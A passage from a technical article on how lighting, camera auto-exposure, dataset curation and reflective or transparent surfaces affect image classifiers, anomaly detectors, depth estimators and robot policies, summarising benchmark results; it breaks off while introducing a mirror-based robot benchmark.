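Suppose a camera adjusts its exposure to keep the average pixel value at 0.2, and a plain tabletop fills the frame, so every pixel is 0.2. The sun comes out, and the reflection of a window, 50 times as bright as the table, now covers 15% of the frame. The reflection clips at 1 and contributes 0.15 to the average. To keep the average at 0.2, the camera reduces the exposure until the other 85% of the frame contributes only 0.05, which gives the table a pixel value of 0.059. The table outside the reflection is now less than a third as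 bright in the image, although the light falling on it has not changed.

A reflection that covers 5% of the frame lowers the table's value only to 0.16, because clipping limits its effect on the average. If the camera could measure the reflection's full brightness, the table's value would fall to about 0.06.

Exposure also depends on where the camera measures the light. The Linux kernel documentation's *Camera Control Reference* lists four metering modes: an even average over the frame, an average that favours the centre, a small spot in the centre, and a combination of several zones that differs between devices. Two cameras can therefore expose the same scene differently. It also notes that snow tends to look grey when a camera relies on the average, because the camera reduces the exposure of any bright scene.

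On a robot, the average brightness of the image can change whenever the arm moves. If a wrist camera passes over a sunlit steel bowl, the camera lowers its exposure and a nearby block becomes darker in the image. The images used to train a policy may not show the block that dark if none of them included such a bowl.

### White balance and gamma encoding

White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors so that white and grey surfaces look neutral. If white paper under a yellowish lamp has the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, multiplying red by 0.75 and blue by 2 makes all three equal. The camera usually has to guess the lamp's colour. A simple method assumes the colours in a scene average to grey. When a red tablecloth fills the frame, this method makes the cloth greyer and gives a white cup on it a blue-green tint. One set of factors also cannot correct for two light sources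 at once, such as sunlight and the bluer skylight in a shadow.

Gamma encoding then brightens dark values more than bright ones:

encoded value = (linear value)^(1/γ)

With a typical γ of 2.2, the encoded value of the tabletop falls from 0.48 to 0.28 when the reflection appears, so a 3.4-fold drop in light becomes a 1.7-fold drop in pixel value. The previous section's formulas apply to the values before this encoding, which changes the red block's ratio of red to green from 10 to about 2.8. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists further steps in a typical camera, including noise removal, sharpening, and tone mapping, which compresses a wide range of brightness into the range a screen can display.

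### A robot arm in a dim room

In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) measured how much of a change in room light reaches a robot policy. The robot was an SO-101, a low-cost arm with six joints, with one USB camera in front of it and another on its wrist. In each trial, it had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface). Each policy then attempted the same ten ball positions at about 520 lux and, a day later, at about 45 lux, making 80 trials in all.

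| Policy | Successes at about 520 lux | Successes at about 45 lux |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The overall success rate fell by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 19. Cowling estimates about a 2% chance that the true average drop is at least 20 points, and a 19% chance that it is at least 10. Results for single policies are much less certain because, with ten trials in each condition, a statistical test would detect a fall from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time. Cowling accidentally ran Diffusion Policy twice in low light. It succeeded in seven of ten trials both times, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as expected by chance.

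The success rate may have hardly changed because the recorded images did not get much darker. The light reaching the cameras' positions fell by a factor of about 10, but mean image brightness fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. With a γ of 2.2, those drops correspond to 7% and 38% less light. Without any compensation, mean brightness would have fallen from about 161 to about 55 on a 0–255 scale. When Cowling checked the settings after the trials, both cameras were on automatic exposure and white balance, which probably made up most of the difference.

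The experiment therefore does not show that the four policies tolerate dark images, because they never received any. Testing that would have required locking the exposure at its setting from the demonstrations, which Cowling did not do. The experiment also left out glare, hard shadows and light brighter than in training. Automatic exposure cannot remove a shadow's edge or recover a clipped highlight, so the result is little evidence of how the policies would perform in those cases.

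The low light also differed in colour and direction, because Cowling switched off the lamps and partly blocked the daylight. This brought the front camera's colours closer to those in the training images. In the "normal" condition, at 520 lux, the light level nearly matched that of the demonstrations, but the camera's images were 47% more saturated than in training. At 45 lux, they were only 6% less saturated. Cowling found no sign of extra motion blur in low light, but could not measure noise because video compression had removed most of the grain from the recordings.

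### Photographs taken with many camera settings

Two collections of photographs show how much camera settings matter to image classifiers. The first, ImageNet-ES, consists of the screen photographs that Baek and colleagues took with the lamps on or off. For the test set, they photographed 1,000 of the pictures under each lamp setting, using 27 manual camera settings and taking five automatic shots of each picture. The manual settings combined three values each of gain, exposure time and aperture. Without clipping, the brightest combination would record a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest.

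ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, identified 86.3% of the original pictures. Its accuracy was 32.2% with automatic exposure, 50.2% on average over the manual settings and 80.1% at the best manual setting. DINOv2-g, a much larger model trained on more images, lost far less accuracy. It scored 84.3% with automatic exposure and 94.2% at the best manual setting.

A screen produces its own light, so the lamps had a limited effect. For ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, printed the same 1,000 pictures on plastic sheets and lit them in six ways, varying the strength and direction of two lamps. With the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots, this gave 192,000 photographs. They tested 12 classifiers on both collections and reported these average accuracies:

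| | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average over manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single manual setting | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Best manual setting for each photograph and model | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The best single setting is the one with the highest average accuracy over all 12 classifiers and both collections. It beat automatic exposure by 14 points on the screen and 24 on the prints. The last row is too optimistic as a target because it counts a picture as correct if any of 27 photographs leads to the right answer. That may be why the screen score is higher than the score for the original pictures. The last row still suggests that choosing camera settings to suit the model could help.

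Digital corrections did not make up for poor exposure in these collections. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% on the original pictures to 49.0% on the automatic shots of the screen and 37.7% on those of the prints. They also tried seven methods that adapt CLIP to each new image. Adding digital changes in brightness and colour made all seven less accurate on the photographs of the screen. This is consistent with information having been lost when the photographs were taken, though the methods may also have used the altered images poorly.

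A later study suggests that automatic exposure may not generally do so badly. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the pictures used in ImageNet-ES Diverse and photographed them in four ways, varying the print size and zoom. On the original photographs of these pictures, average accuracy was 28.4% with automatic exposure and 51.5% with the best single manual setting. On the new photographs, accuracy with automatic exposure ranged from 53.9% to 87.6%, always within 1.3 points of the best single manual setting.

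One possible reason is that a typical picture in ImageNet-ES Diverse filled about 0.2% of the frame, so the exposure depended almost entirely on the white sheet and the background. If the white areas dominated the camera's measurement, the picture would come out too dark, as many did. But Yuan and colleagues also photographed equally small prints on white pages in one of their four set-ups, and automatic exposure did well there, so white surroundings alone cannot explain the gap. Differences in print quality, lighting or the cameras' measuring methods may have contributed.

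Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects under three kinds of lighting. Automatic exposure scored 62.5% and the best single manual setting 54.9%, but with only 12 combinations of object and lighting, this difference could easily be due to chance. They did not repeat the screen experiment, so its large losses under automatic exposure have not been checked in a comparable way.

### Why a lux reading does not describe the test

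Researchers testing robustness should report whether they changed the room light or the image brightness, since the two are different. If automatic exposure is on, dimming the lamps tests the camera and the model together, which is the relevant test for deciding whether a robot can work in a dim room. Testing the model alone requires locked exposure. Cowling recommends locking it at the training setting, recording all camera settings, and comparing the brightness and colour of the test images with those of the training images.

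ImageNet-ES gives a rough idea of how much the choice between automatic exposure and fixed manual settings matters. Across four classifiers, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure and by as much as 18.2 points with fixed manual settings. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the 18.2-point change comes from the most sensitive of the 27 settings.

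Simulated tests can make a model look more fragile in dim light than it would be on a real robot. A program that darkens a finished image, or a renderer that dims a lamp without adjusting the virtual camera, skips the exposure correction that a real camera would make. Because of gamma encoding, halving an image's pixel values corresponds to removing about 78% of the light, and automatic exposure would usually compensate for a drop of that size. But the edited image also lacks the extra noise and motion blur of a real photograph in dim light, which can make the test too easy. Simulated darkness is most realistic for cameras with fixed exposure and for scenes so dark that automatic exposure has reached its limit.

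## What models learn from curated images

The lighting a model learns from depends on the habits of the people who take its training images. Someone photographing a glazed mug for an online shop usually uses large, soft lamps, because a bare bulb leaves glare on the glaze. Tourists take pictures with the sun behind them, and robotics laboratories often record all their demonstrations under the same ceiling lamps.

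If p(x) is the probability of a view x, the dataset contains views in proportion to

p(x | kept) ∝ p(kept | x) × p(x)

where p(kept | x) is the chance that somebody takes the picture and keeps it. Suppose 20% of all views of the mug show strong glare. If photographers keep half of the views without glare but only one in 50 of the views with it, about 1% of their pictures show glare. If the people who build the dataset are equally selective, the share falls to about 0.04%, or one picture in 2,500.

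*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) notes that such selection makes many backgrounds, object positions and lighting conditions rare in datasets gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

In curated images, the type of object is also correlated with the lighting. Photographers often light wine glasses from behind, to bring out the edges, and mugs from the front. In a dataset of such pictures, a bright outline is good evidence for a wine glass. A model that relies on the outline makes few mistakes in training, so training does little to teach it what a wine glass looks like under other lighting.

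### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and point to related findings in animal psychology and education.

Suppose a model has to tell steel lids from plastic ones. A worker photographed most of the steel lids at a bright bench and most of the plastic lids at a dim one, so the brightness of a training image predicts the material correctly 95% of the time. The shape of the rim predicts it correctly 90% of the time. In the factory, both kinds of lid pass under the same lamps, and brightness predicts the material no better than chance.

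| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 95% | 50% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |

Training favors the rule that makes the fewest errors, which here is to classify by brightness. The model would also reach 95% accuracy on test images from the same collection, so the developers would have no warning that it relies on brightness.

Using both cues does not help in this example. If their errors are independent, the cues disagree on 14% of the training images. Only brightness is right on 9.5% of the images, and only shape is right on 4.5%, so the best policy is to follow brightness whenever they disagree, which means ignoring shape. Even an ideal learner with unlimited images of this kind would therefore fall to 50% accuracy in the factory. It would also be overconfident when the cues disagree, because the training data justify 68% confidence in brightness, but brightness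 is right in only 10% of these cases in the factory.

Real images contain more cues, which reduces the effect. Suppose the texture of the lid gives the right answer 85% of the time in both settings. Shape and texture together now outweigh brightness, so the best rule is a majority vote of the three cues. This rule is right 97.4% of the time in training and 87.5% in use. The model still relies partly on the lighting, but its accuracy falls by about 10 points instead of 45.

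More varied training images can also remove the shortcut. If the worker chose the bench at random for a fraction q of the lids, brightness would give the correct label for (95 − 45q)% of the training images. If brightness and shape were the only cues, shape would be the more accurate rule once q exceeded one ninth, or about 11%. Real networks learn gradually and do not always find the best rule, so this figure is not a target for an actual dataset.

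Bordes and colleagues at Meta ran a training experiment of this kind with backgrounds instead of lighting. For *PUG* (2023), they used a game engine to render 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera directions. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds identified 80% of the animals on the other 14, compared with over 99% on its training images. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy on the remaining 34 was much lower.

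Training the model on some of the animals against every background then lowered its accuracy on combinations that were not in the training set. This is probably because the extra backgrounds appeared in training only with those animals, so the model could use the background to identify the animal. The same procedure with textures raised accuracy, so adding partial variety can either help or create a new shortcut.

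### New photographs of familiar objects

ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the main benchmark for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original.

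The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new test set, and each point of progress on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images, because the newest models would then have lost the most accuracy. Small differences in how people select images can therefore matter a great deal. Recht and colleagues did not control the lighting, so nobody can say how much of the drop in accuracy it caused.

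Barbu and colleagues deliberately varied the conditions in their ObjectNet dataset by paying people to photograph household objects at home. A phone app assigned each worker one of four rooms, an orientation for the object and one of three camera angles. It showed a labelled box instead of example pictures, to avoid steering workers towards typical objects. After discarding almost half of the submissions, the team had 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

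On these shared categories, six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven people named about 95% of the objects correctly, so most of the images contained enough information to identify the object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) raises the objection that Barbu and colleagues gave whole scenes to classifiers trained mostly on single objects in ImageNet. Some of the drop may therefore come from clutter.

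ObjectNet does not isolate lighting either. Accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles, and choosing the better conditions restored most of the lost accuracy. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, concluded that lighting was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms separately for each category before averaging. With only about 40 pictures per category and room, chance alone would put more than 10 points between the best and worst rooms, so choosing the best conditions partly means choosing lucky results. Rooms also differ in their lamps and windows, so lighting may explain some of the apparent effect of the room.

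The dataset probably also leaves out some of the worst lighting. Workers had to confirm that each picture was not too blurry, and Barbu and colleagues note that cheap cameras often take unrecognisable pictures in indoor light unless the user holds them steady. The researchers left controls for lighting to future versions.

### Changing the lamp in a rendered scene

A renderer can change the colour of a lamp without changing the object, background or camera. Bordes and colleagues did this in a second dataset, PUG: ImageNet, which contains 88,328 images of 724 digital objects from 151 ImageNet categories. They varied one factor at a time. When that factor was lighting, accuracy across 11 models ranged from 3.3% to 19.1%. DINOv2, an encoder (the part of a model that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model to use), scored 6.1%, compared with 30.9% when only the background changed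 and 84.5% on ImageNet itself.

These figures do not show that lighting is the hardest factor. *PUG* describes the lighting settings as seven intensities but lists seven colours: white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. Bordes and colleagues rendered the lighting images in an opera house, but the images for most other factors on a bare salt flat. Without a separate score for white light in the opera house, the figures cannot show how much of the loss comes from the coloured lamps and how much from the scene.

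In *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, Gutbier (2025) avoided this problem by rendering every combination of eight backgrounds, six materials, four lamp colours, eight camera positions and two fog settings. With four digital models for each of seven kinds of object, this gave 86,016 images. ConvNeXt-Large, the best of the eight classifiers tested, identified 37.5% of them. The table gives its accuracy at the best and worst setting of each factor, averaged over the other factors.

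| Factor | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Front, 61% | Right side, 27% |
| Material | Original, 49% | Checkerboard, 25% |
| Background | Sand desert, 42% | Slate quarry, 32% |
| Lamp colour | White, 40% | Blue, 35% |
| Fog | With fog, 40% | Without fog, 36% |

Lamp colour made a difference of only five points, with green (38%) and red (37%) in between. This average probably understates the effect on an otherwise easy image. ConvNeXt-Large identified 70.5% of the objects shown from the front with their original material, in white light and without fog, but many of the other images were so difficult that it would have failed on them under any lamp. However, strongly coloured lamps are rare outside theatres and bars, and a real camera's white balance would remove some of the tint.

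Accuracy was 32% when brushed metal replaced an object's own texture and 38% when plain white did. The difference may come from the metal's reflections or from the fine grain of its brushed surface. Gloss alone did not seem to reduce accuracy, which was 42% with glossy yellow car paint. The test used only seven kinds of object, so differences this small could easily change with a different selection.

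Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, ran similar tests on newer encoders. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50. The models consistently did better in dim light than in red, blue, green or yellow light, which suggests that they tolerate changes in brightness better than changes in colour. Leinberger also found that further training on ImageNet's labels often made the encoders depend more on the background. A robust encoder can therefore learn shortcuts from the labelled images that developers use to adapt it.

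None of these three datasets varies the direction of the lamp on its own.

### Factory inspection under unfamiliar lamps

Factory inspection systems have to find small defects on shiny and transparent products. Real defects are rare and varied, so developers often train the system only on flawless products and have it mark anything unusual. Such a system can mistake a reflection in a new place for a defect. *PIAD* (2025) notes that one precaution is to inspect products in a room with controlled lighting, since differences from the training images make defects harder to locate.

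In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) released more than 8,000 photographs of eight products to test what happens when the lighting changes. According to *SuperAD* (2025), each scene has at least four lighting conditions: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional lamps. MVTec, the machine-vision company that publishes the dataset, provides one test set under regular lighting and another of the same scenes under varied lighting. Because the products and their defects are identical in both sets, comparing them isolates the effect of light much better than ObjectNet can.

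Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, built an inspection method on DINOv3. It runs the encoder on flawless products and stores the resulting numbers for small patches of each image. It then compares every patch of a new image with the most similar stored patches and marks the patch as defective if the difference is large. Their measure of success is the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

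where P is the share of marked pixels that are really defective and R is the share of defective pixels that the method marks. The table compares SuperADD with its predecessor SuperAD, which uses DINOv2, and with an older method, EfficientAD. Each cell gives the F1 score in per cent under regular lighting, then under varied lighting.

| Product | EfficientAD | SuperAD | SuperADD |
|---|---|---|---|
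| Can (reflective) | 0.8 → 0.1 | 17.3 → 1.9 | 11.6 → 0.4 |
| Sheet metal (reflective) | 9.3 → 3.8 | 59.5 → 59.7 | 55.7 → 55.5 |
| Vial (transparent) | 30.5 → 26.5 | 42.8 → 40.8 | 64.4 → 63.5 |
| Fruit jelly (transparent) | 20.8 → 18.2 | 41.3 → 40.9 | 68.0 → 67.8 |
| Fabric | 7.6 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 65.3 | 88.5 → 86.1 |
| Wall plugs | 4.4 → 0.3 | 13.7 → 6.7 | 26.4 → 18.4 |
| Rice | 15.0 → 0.5 | 60.9 → 61.2 | 73.8 → 74.3 |
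| Walnuts | 34.6 → 13.3 | 69.1 → 69.1 | 70.9 → 68.8 |
| Mean | 15.4 → 8.0 | 47.8 → 43.2 | 57.4 → 54.4 |

EfficientAD loses about half of its average score when the lighting varies, while SuperADD loses only 3.1 points. The encoder may not be the only reason for this smaller loss, because Roming and colleagues also multiplied the training images' pixel values by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate changes in exposure. The set with varied lighting also includes some images taken under familiar lighting, so the loss under unfamiliar lighting alone is probably larger.

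Cans and wall plugs account for almost four-fifths of SuperADD's loss. All three methods find almost none of the defects on cans once the lighting varies, yet SuperAD and SuperADD do as well as before on sheet metal, which is also reflective, so a reflective surface alone doesn't predict failure. The defects on the cans are very fine, and Roming and colleagues describe those in the public test images as barely visible to the human eye, so a small change in the reflections may hide them. A can is also curved, so it reflects lamps from many more directions than a flat sheet does.

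The averages also combine very different kinds of lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports each kind separately for INP-Former, a method that rebuilds the normal parts of an image from a few summaries of it, called prototypes, and treats whatever it cannot rebuild as a defect. The paper uses two measures: how reliably the method scores defective images above flawless ones, and how well it outlines the defects while marking few normal pixels. The table shows the change from regular lighting, in percentage points, for versions with one and six prototypes.

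| Lighting | Detecting defective images (1 / 6 prototypes) | Outlining defects (1 / 6 prototypes) |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.7 / +1.1 | −0.3 / +0.5 |
| Shift 1 | −5.1 / −1.7 | −4.3 / −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | −0.2 / −0.2 | +0.5 / −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | −6.7 / −2.5 | −1.4 / −5.9 |

Overexposure made almost no difference, which fits Leinberger's finding that a change in light level does relatively little harm. A test that only brightened the images would have missed the much larger losses under shifts 1 and 3. The figures come from one training run per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

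The three lighting shifts in MVTec AD 2 do not separate the direction of the light from its colour, because the same label can stand for different lighting changes on different products. The dataset also shows each product from only one camera position. A larger dataset, from *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025), contains 119,880 images of 20 kinds of object, some of them metal, taken from 12 camera positions under 10 lighting set-ups.

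## How reflections mislead depth estimates and robot grasps

An inspection system only has to detect whether a product looks wrong, but a robot also has to locate it, and reflections make this difficult. Some of the resulting errors follow from simple geometry and are large enough to make a gripper close on empty air.

### How two cameras measure distance

A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted sideways, which is its disparity. Suppose the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels. A point at distance Z and sideways position X appears at fX/Z in the left image and at f(X − B)/Z in the right one. Subtracting gives the disparity s:

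s = fB/Z, so Z = fB/s

With cameras 5 cm apart and a focal length of 600 pixels, a point 50 cm away has a disparity of 60 pixels.

The formula works only if both cameras see the same physical point. To find it, the software looks for small patches with similar pixel values, assuming that a point on a surface looks the same from both positions. This is nearly true of matte surfaces, but a reflection on a shiny surface shifts with the camera's position, so the software can match two different points and calculate a distance that is wrong for both.

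### Objects behind a flat mirror

Suppose an object is a distance d above a mirrored tabletop. A ray of light leaves it at an angle θ from the vertical and hits the mirror at a sideways distance of d tan θ. It bounces off at the same angle. If we extend the reflected ray backwards through the mirror, it meets the vertical line through the object at a depth of

(d tan θ) / tan θ = d

The angle cancels out, so all the reflected rays seem to come from a single point, as far behind the mirror as the object is in front. OpenStax's *2.2 Spherical Mirrors* gives the same rule. If a stereo camera looks straight down from 60 cm above the table and a gripper hovers 10 cm above it, the gripper's reflection appears 70 cm away from the camera, or 10 cm below the tabletop.

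Both cameras see the reflection at the same point in space, so the match is as good as it would be for a real gripper. Muryy, Welchman and colleagues (2013) point out in *Specular reflections and the estimation of shape from binocular disparity* that the reflections in an ideal flat mirror cannot reveal the depth of its surface, even in principle. Software needs other evidence, such as the mirror's frame, dust on the glass or a reflection of the robot itself.

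### Highlights behind a curved surface

A convex surface, such as the outside of a steel bowl, forms its reflections closer to the surface. Suppose the surface has a radius R and a distant lamp shines from roughly the direction of the cameras, so that its rays arrive parallel. A ray that strikes the surface a small distance h from the central line meets a normal tilted by about h/R radians. Reflection doubles this angle, so the ray leaves at 2h/R from its original direction. If we extend it backwards, it crosses the central line at a depth of about

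h / (2h/R) = R/2

This depth does not depend on h, so the highlight appears at about the same point to nearby cameras, half a radius behind the surface. For a radius of 4 cm, that is 2 cm.

Suppose the surface is 50 cm from the stereo camera described above. The two cameras see the highlight at places about 2 mm apart on the surface, but the software treats them as one point. This lowers the disparity from 60 pixels to about 58 and raises the calculated distance from 50 to 52 cm. A gripper sent to that distance would push 2 cm into the object.

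Flatter surfaces give larger errors. On a car door with a radius of curvature of 2 metres, the highlight would appear a metre behind the paint. On a tin can, the error also depends on the can's orientation. If a can with a radius of 3.3 cm stands upright and the cameras are side by side, the highlight appears about 1.7 cm behind the surface. If the can lies parallel to the line between the cameras, it acts like a flat mirror in that direction, and the highlight appears as far behind the can as the lamp is in front.

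Blake (1985), in *Specular Stereo*, noted that highlights appear in front of concave surfaces, such as the inside of a bowl. He also showed how to calculate a surface's curvature from the disparity of its highlights. A vision system can therefore use the error, but only if it can identify the bright spot as a highlight.

People make the same mistake on simple shapes. Muryy and colleagues showed volunteers computer-generated objects in stereo and asked them to move small dots until the dots seemed to lie on the surface. When the reflections were fixed to the object like paint, the volunteers placed the dots accurately. With mirror reflections on a nearly spherical object, they placed the dots close to the false surface formed by the reflections. They did better in some places on lumpier objects, apparently because they ignored reflections whose depth changed too abruptly or whose positions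 differed vertically between the two eyes.

Many stereo programs search for a match only along a single image row, so they do not measure these vertical offsets. Rejecting poor matches would not help much either. Muryy, Fleming and Welchman (2016) found in *‘Proto-rivalry’* that for most places on a mirrored object, the best-matching patches in the two views had a correlation of about 0.965, where 1 is a perfect match.

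### Depth sensors that supply their own light

Many depth cameras project infrared light. Some cast a pattern of dots and calculate distance from where the dots appear in the image. Time-of-flight sensors measure the time t that light takes to reach a surface and return and calculate distance as ct/2, where c is the speed of light.

Both methods need light to return from the surface itself. Polished metal reflects most of the light in the mirror direction, so the sensor often receives nothing and leaves a hole in its depth map. If the metal faces the sensor directly, the returning light may be bright enough to saturate the sensor. Glass lets most of the light through, so the sensor may measure the table behind it. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that transparent objects can cause missing readings or readings from surfaces behind them, while shiny and translucent objects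 can make depth noisy, distorted or incomplete.

A depth sensor pointed at a mirror usually returns a complete but false reading. Suppose a time-of-flight sensor faces a mirror 1 metre away, and the mirror reflects a chair standing 2 metres in front of it. The light travels 3 metres to the chair and 3 metres back, so the sensor places the chair 3 metres away, or 2 metres behind the mirror. A stereo camera would place it at the same spot, so agreement between two kinds of depth sensor is weak evidence that something is really there.

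Using shading to refine a rough depth map can add further errors. Or-El and colleagues explained in 2015 that most methods for doing this assumed matte surfaces. To account for the sudden brightness of a highlight, these methods had to change the object's estimated shape, which distorted the surface.

Researchers have also used colour images to repair depth maps. ClearGrasp, presented by Shreeyak Sajjan and colleagues in 2020, estimates the 3D shape of transparent objects so that robots can pick them up. Researchers still commonly test newer methods on its photographs of real objects.

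### What single-image models infer

A single-image depth model estimates depth from the size, position and arrangement of things in an image, without matching points or timing light pulses. It learns how these cues relate to depth from images with known distances. This can help with shiny objects, because a model that recognises a kettle can estimate its shape even if the reflections would confuse a stereo program.

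Glass causes a different difficulty, because a pixel that shows a window also shows the garden behind it. Both depths are correct, but most models can output only one. *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) introduces a set of real photographs labelled with both depths and finds that models differ in which layer they tend to output. Some models' tendency changed without further training when the researchers supplied a filtered image that emphasised edges, so these models had evidently retained some information about both layers.

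A robot that has to grasp a glass or avoid a glass door needs to know the distance to the glass itself. Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2025), in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images of Specular and Transparent Surfaces*, explain that the distances in training data often come from active sensors, which fail on these materials. Correct examples are therefore rare, and many models learn to give the distance to whatever is behind the glass.

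### Measured errors on glass and mirrors

The challenge organised by Zama Ramirez and colleagues used Booster, a set of 12-megapixel images for testing depth estimation on transparent and reflective objects. Booster has 419 stereo pairs from 64 scenes, and a later version added 187 single images. Four teams submitted stereo methods, which the organisers compared with CREStereo, an existing method. The table shows the share of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than four pixels, and the average disparity error in pixels.

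| Method | Over 4 pixels, transparent or mirror | Over 4 pixels, other surfaces | Average error, transparent or mirror | Average error, other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRC-B | 25.4% | 9.2% | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Robot01-vRobotit | 28.3% | 11.2% | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| NJUST-KMG | 28.0% | 6.4% | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| weouibaguette | 32.6% | 3.5% | 18.5 | 1.3 |
| CREStereo | 47.3% | 13.9% | 24.7 | 3.0 |

Errors above four pixels were 2.5 to 9 times as common on transparent and mirror surfaces as on ordinary ones. The method with the fewest such errors on ordinary surfaces, weouibaguette, had the most of any submission on glass and mirrors. A good score on ordinary surfaces is therefore a poor guide to how a stereo method will handle glass or mirrors.

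In the single-image results, by contrast, the winning entry placed 87.7% of transparent and mirror pixels within about 5% of the correct distance, compared with 82.1% of other pixels. The baseline, an older model called ZoeDepth, placed 45.2% of transparent and mirror pixels and 60.2% of other pixels within that range. Training can therefore remove much of the disadvantage on these materials, although the best entries still did poorly on some mirrors and water surfaces.

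These figures overstate how useful the models would be to a robot. Most single-image models estimate depth only up to an unknown scale and offset, so before scoring, the organisers computed

corrected depth = α × predicted depth + β

and chose α and β for the best fit to the true distances. A robot does not have the true distances and would need another way to find α and β. An error of 5% is also 3 cm at a distance of 60 cm, which is enough to miss the stem of a wine glass.

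Averages over whole images can hide the errors that matter most for grasping. On ClearGrasp's real photographs, *OptiGeo* (2026) reports average errors of 2.94% for Depth Anything 3, 1.98% for VGGT and 1.46% for its own largest model. But if glass covered 5% of an image and had a 10% error, and the rest had a 1% error, the average would be only 1.45%. *OptiGeo* notes that errors tend to concentrate around glass doors, mirrors, transparent containers and the edges of shiny objects.

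### Language models that receive misleading depth

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and some also accept depth maps. Yin and colleagues tested whether such models can detect depth map errors caused by mirrors. Their benchmark, MIRA-Bench, has 14,140 questions about 1,011 images of mirrors, windows, water and other reflective surfaces. The questions include which real object a reflection belongs to, where that object is, and whether moving forward risks a collision.

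Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ten models tested, answered 40.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.1% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra was not tested. People, who answered only a sample of the questions, scored 85.0% with colour images alone and 90.7% when they also had depth maps. The researchers had marked the reflective areas for the models, so failing to notice a mirror cannot explain the gap between models and people.

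Questions about the real positions of reflected objects were especially hard. The best model answered 22.3% of them correctly, and the six open-source models scored between 0.4% and 4.4%, about the same as guessing.

Yin and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with and without depth maps. Adding the maps lowered its accuracy on collision questions from 52.6% to 36.0%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. On 10,000 questions about scenes without reflections, adding them changed its accuracy by less than a point, so the extra input alone does not explain the fall.

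However, depth barely changed the model's total score, which went from 30.3% to 29.6%, and it raised accuracy on whether an object was within reach from 57.2% to 61.4%. The published percentages are consistent with there being only 175 collision questions, too few to affect the total much. In a separate comparison on a subset of questions, depth slightly helped GPT-5.4 and a model designed to use depth. People also did better with the same depth maps, so the maps contained useful information, but the models were poor at distinguishing the reliable parts from the unreliable ones.

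### Robot policies tested with mirrors

Liu and colleagues tested how robots act in such scenes using RoboDojo-Mirror, a simulated benchmark that adds mirrors to existing RoboDojo tasks. The tests included stacking blocks on a mirrored table. The policies had no depth sensor and received colour images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, so any errors in position came from how they interpreted the images.

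The study compared five policies: WALL-OSS (a VLA), VPP2 (a world action model), Awomo-0.5, Rex-M1 Preview and GPT-6 Astra (which controlled the robot through tools). The eight tasks were covering blocks with cups, folding clothes, picking up objects, pressing a button a given number of times, inserting tubes, rearranging a T-shaped block, stacking blocks and stacking bowls.

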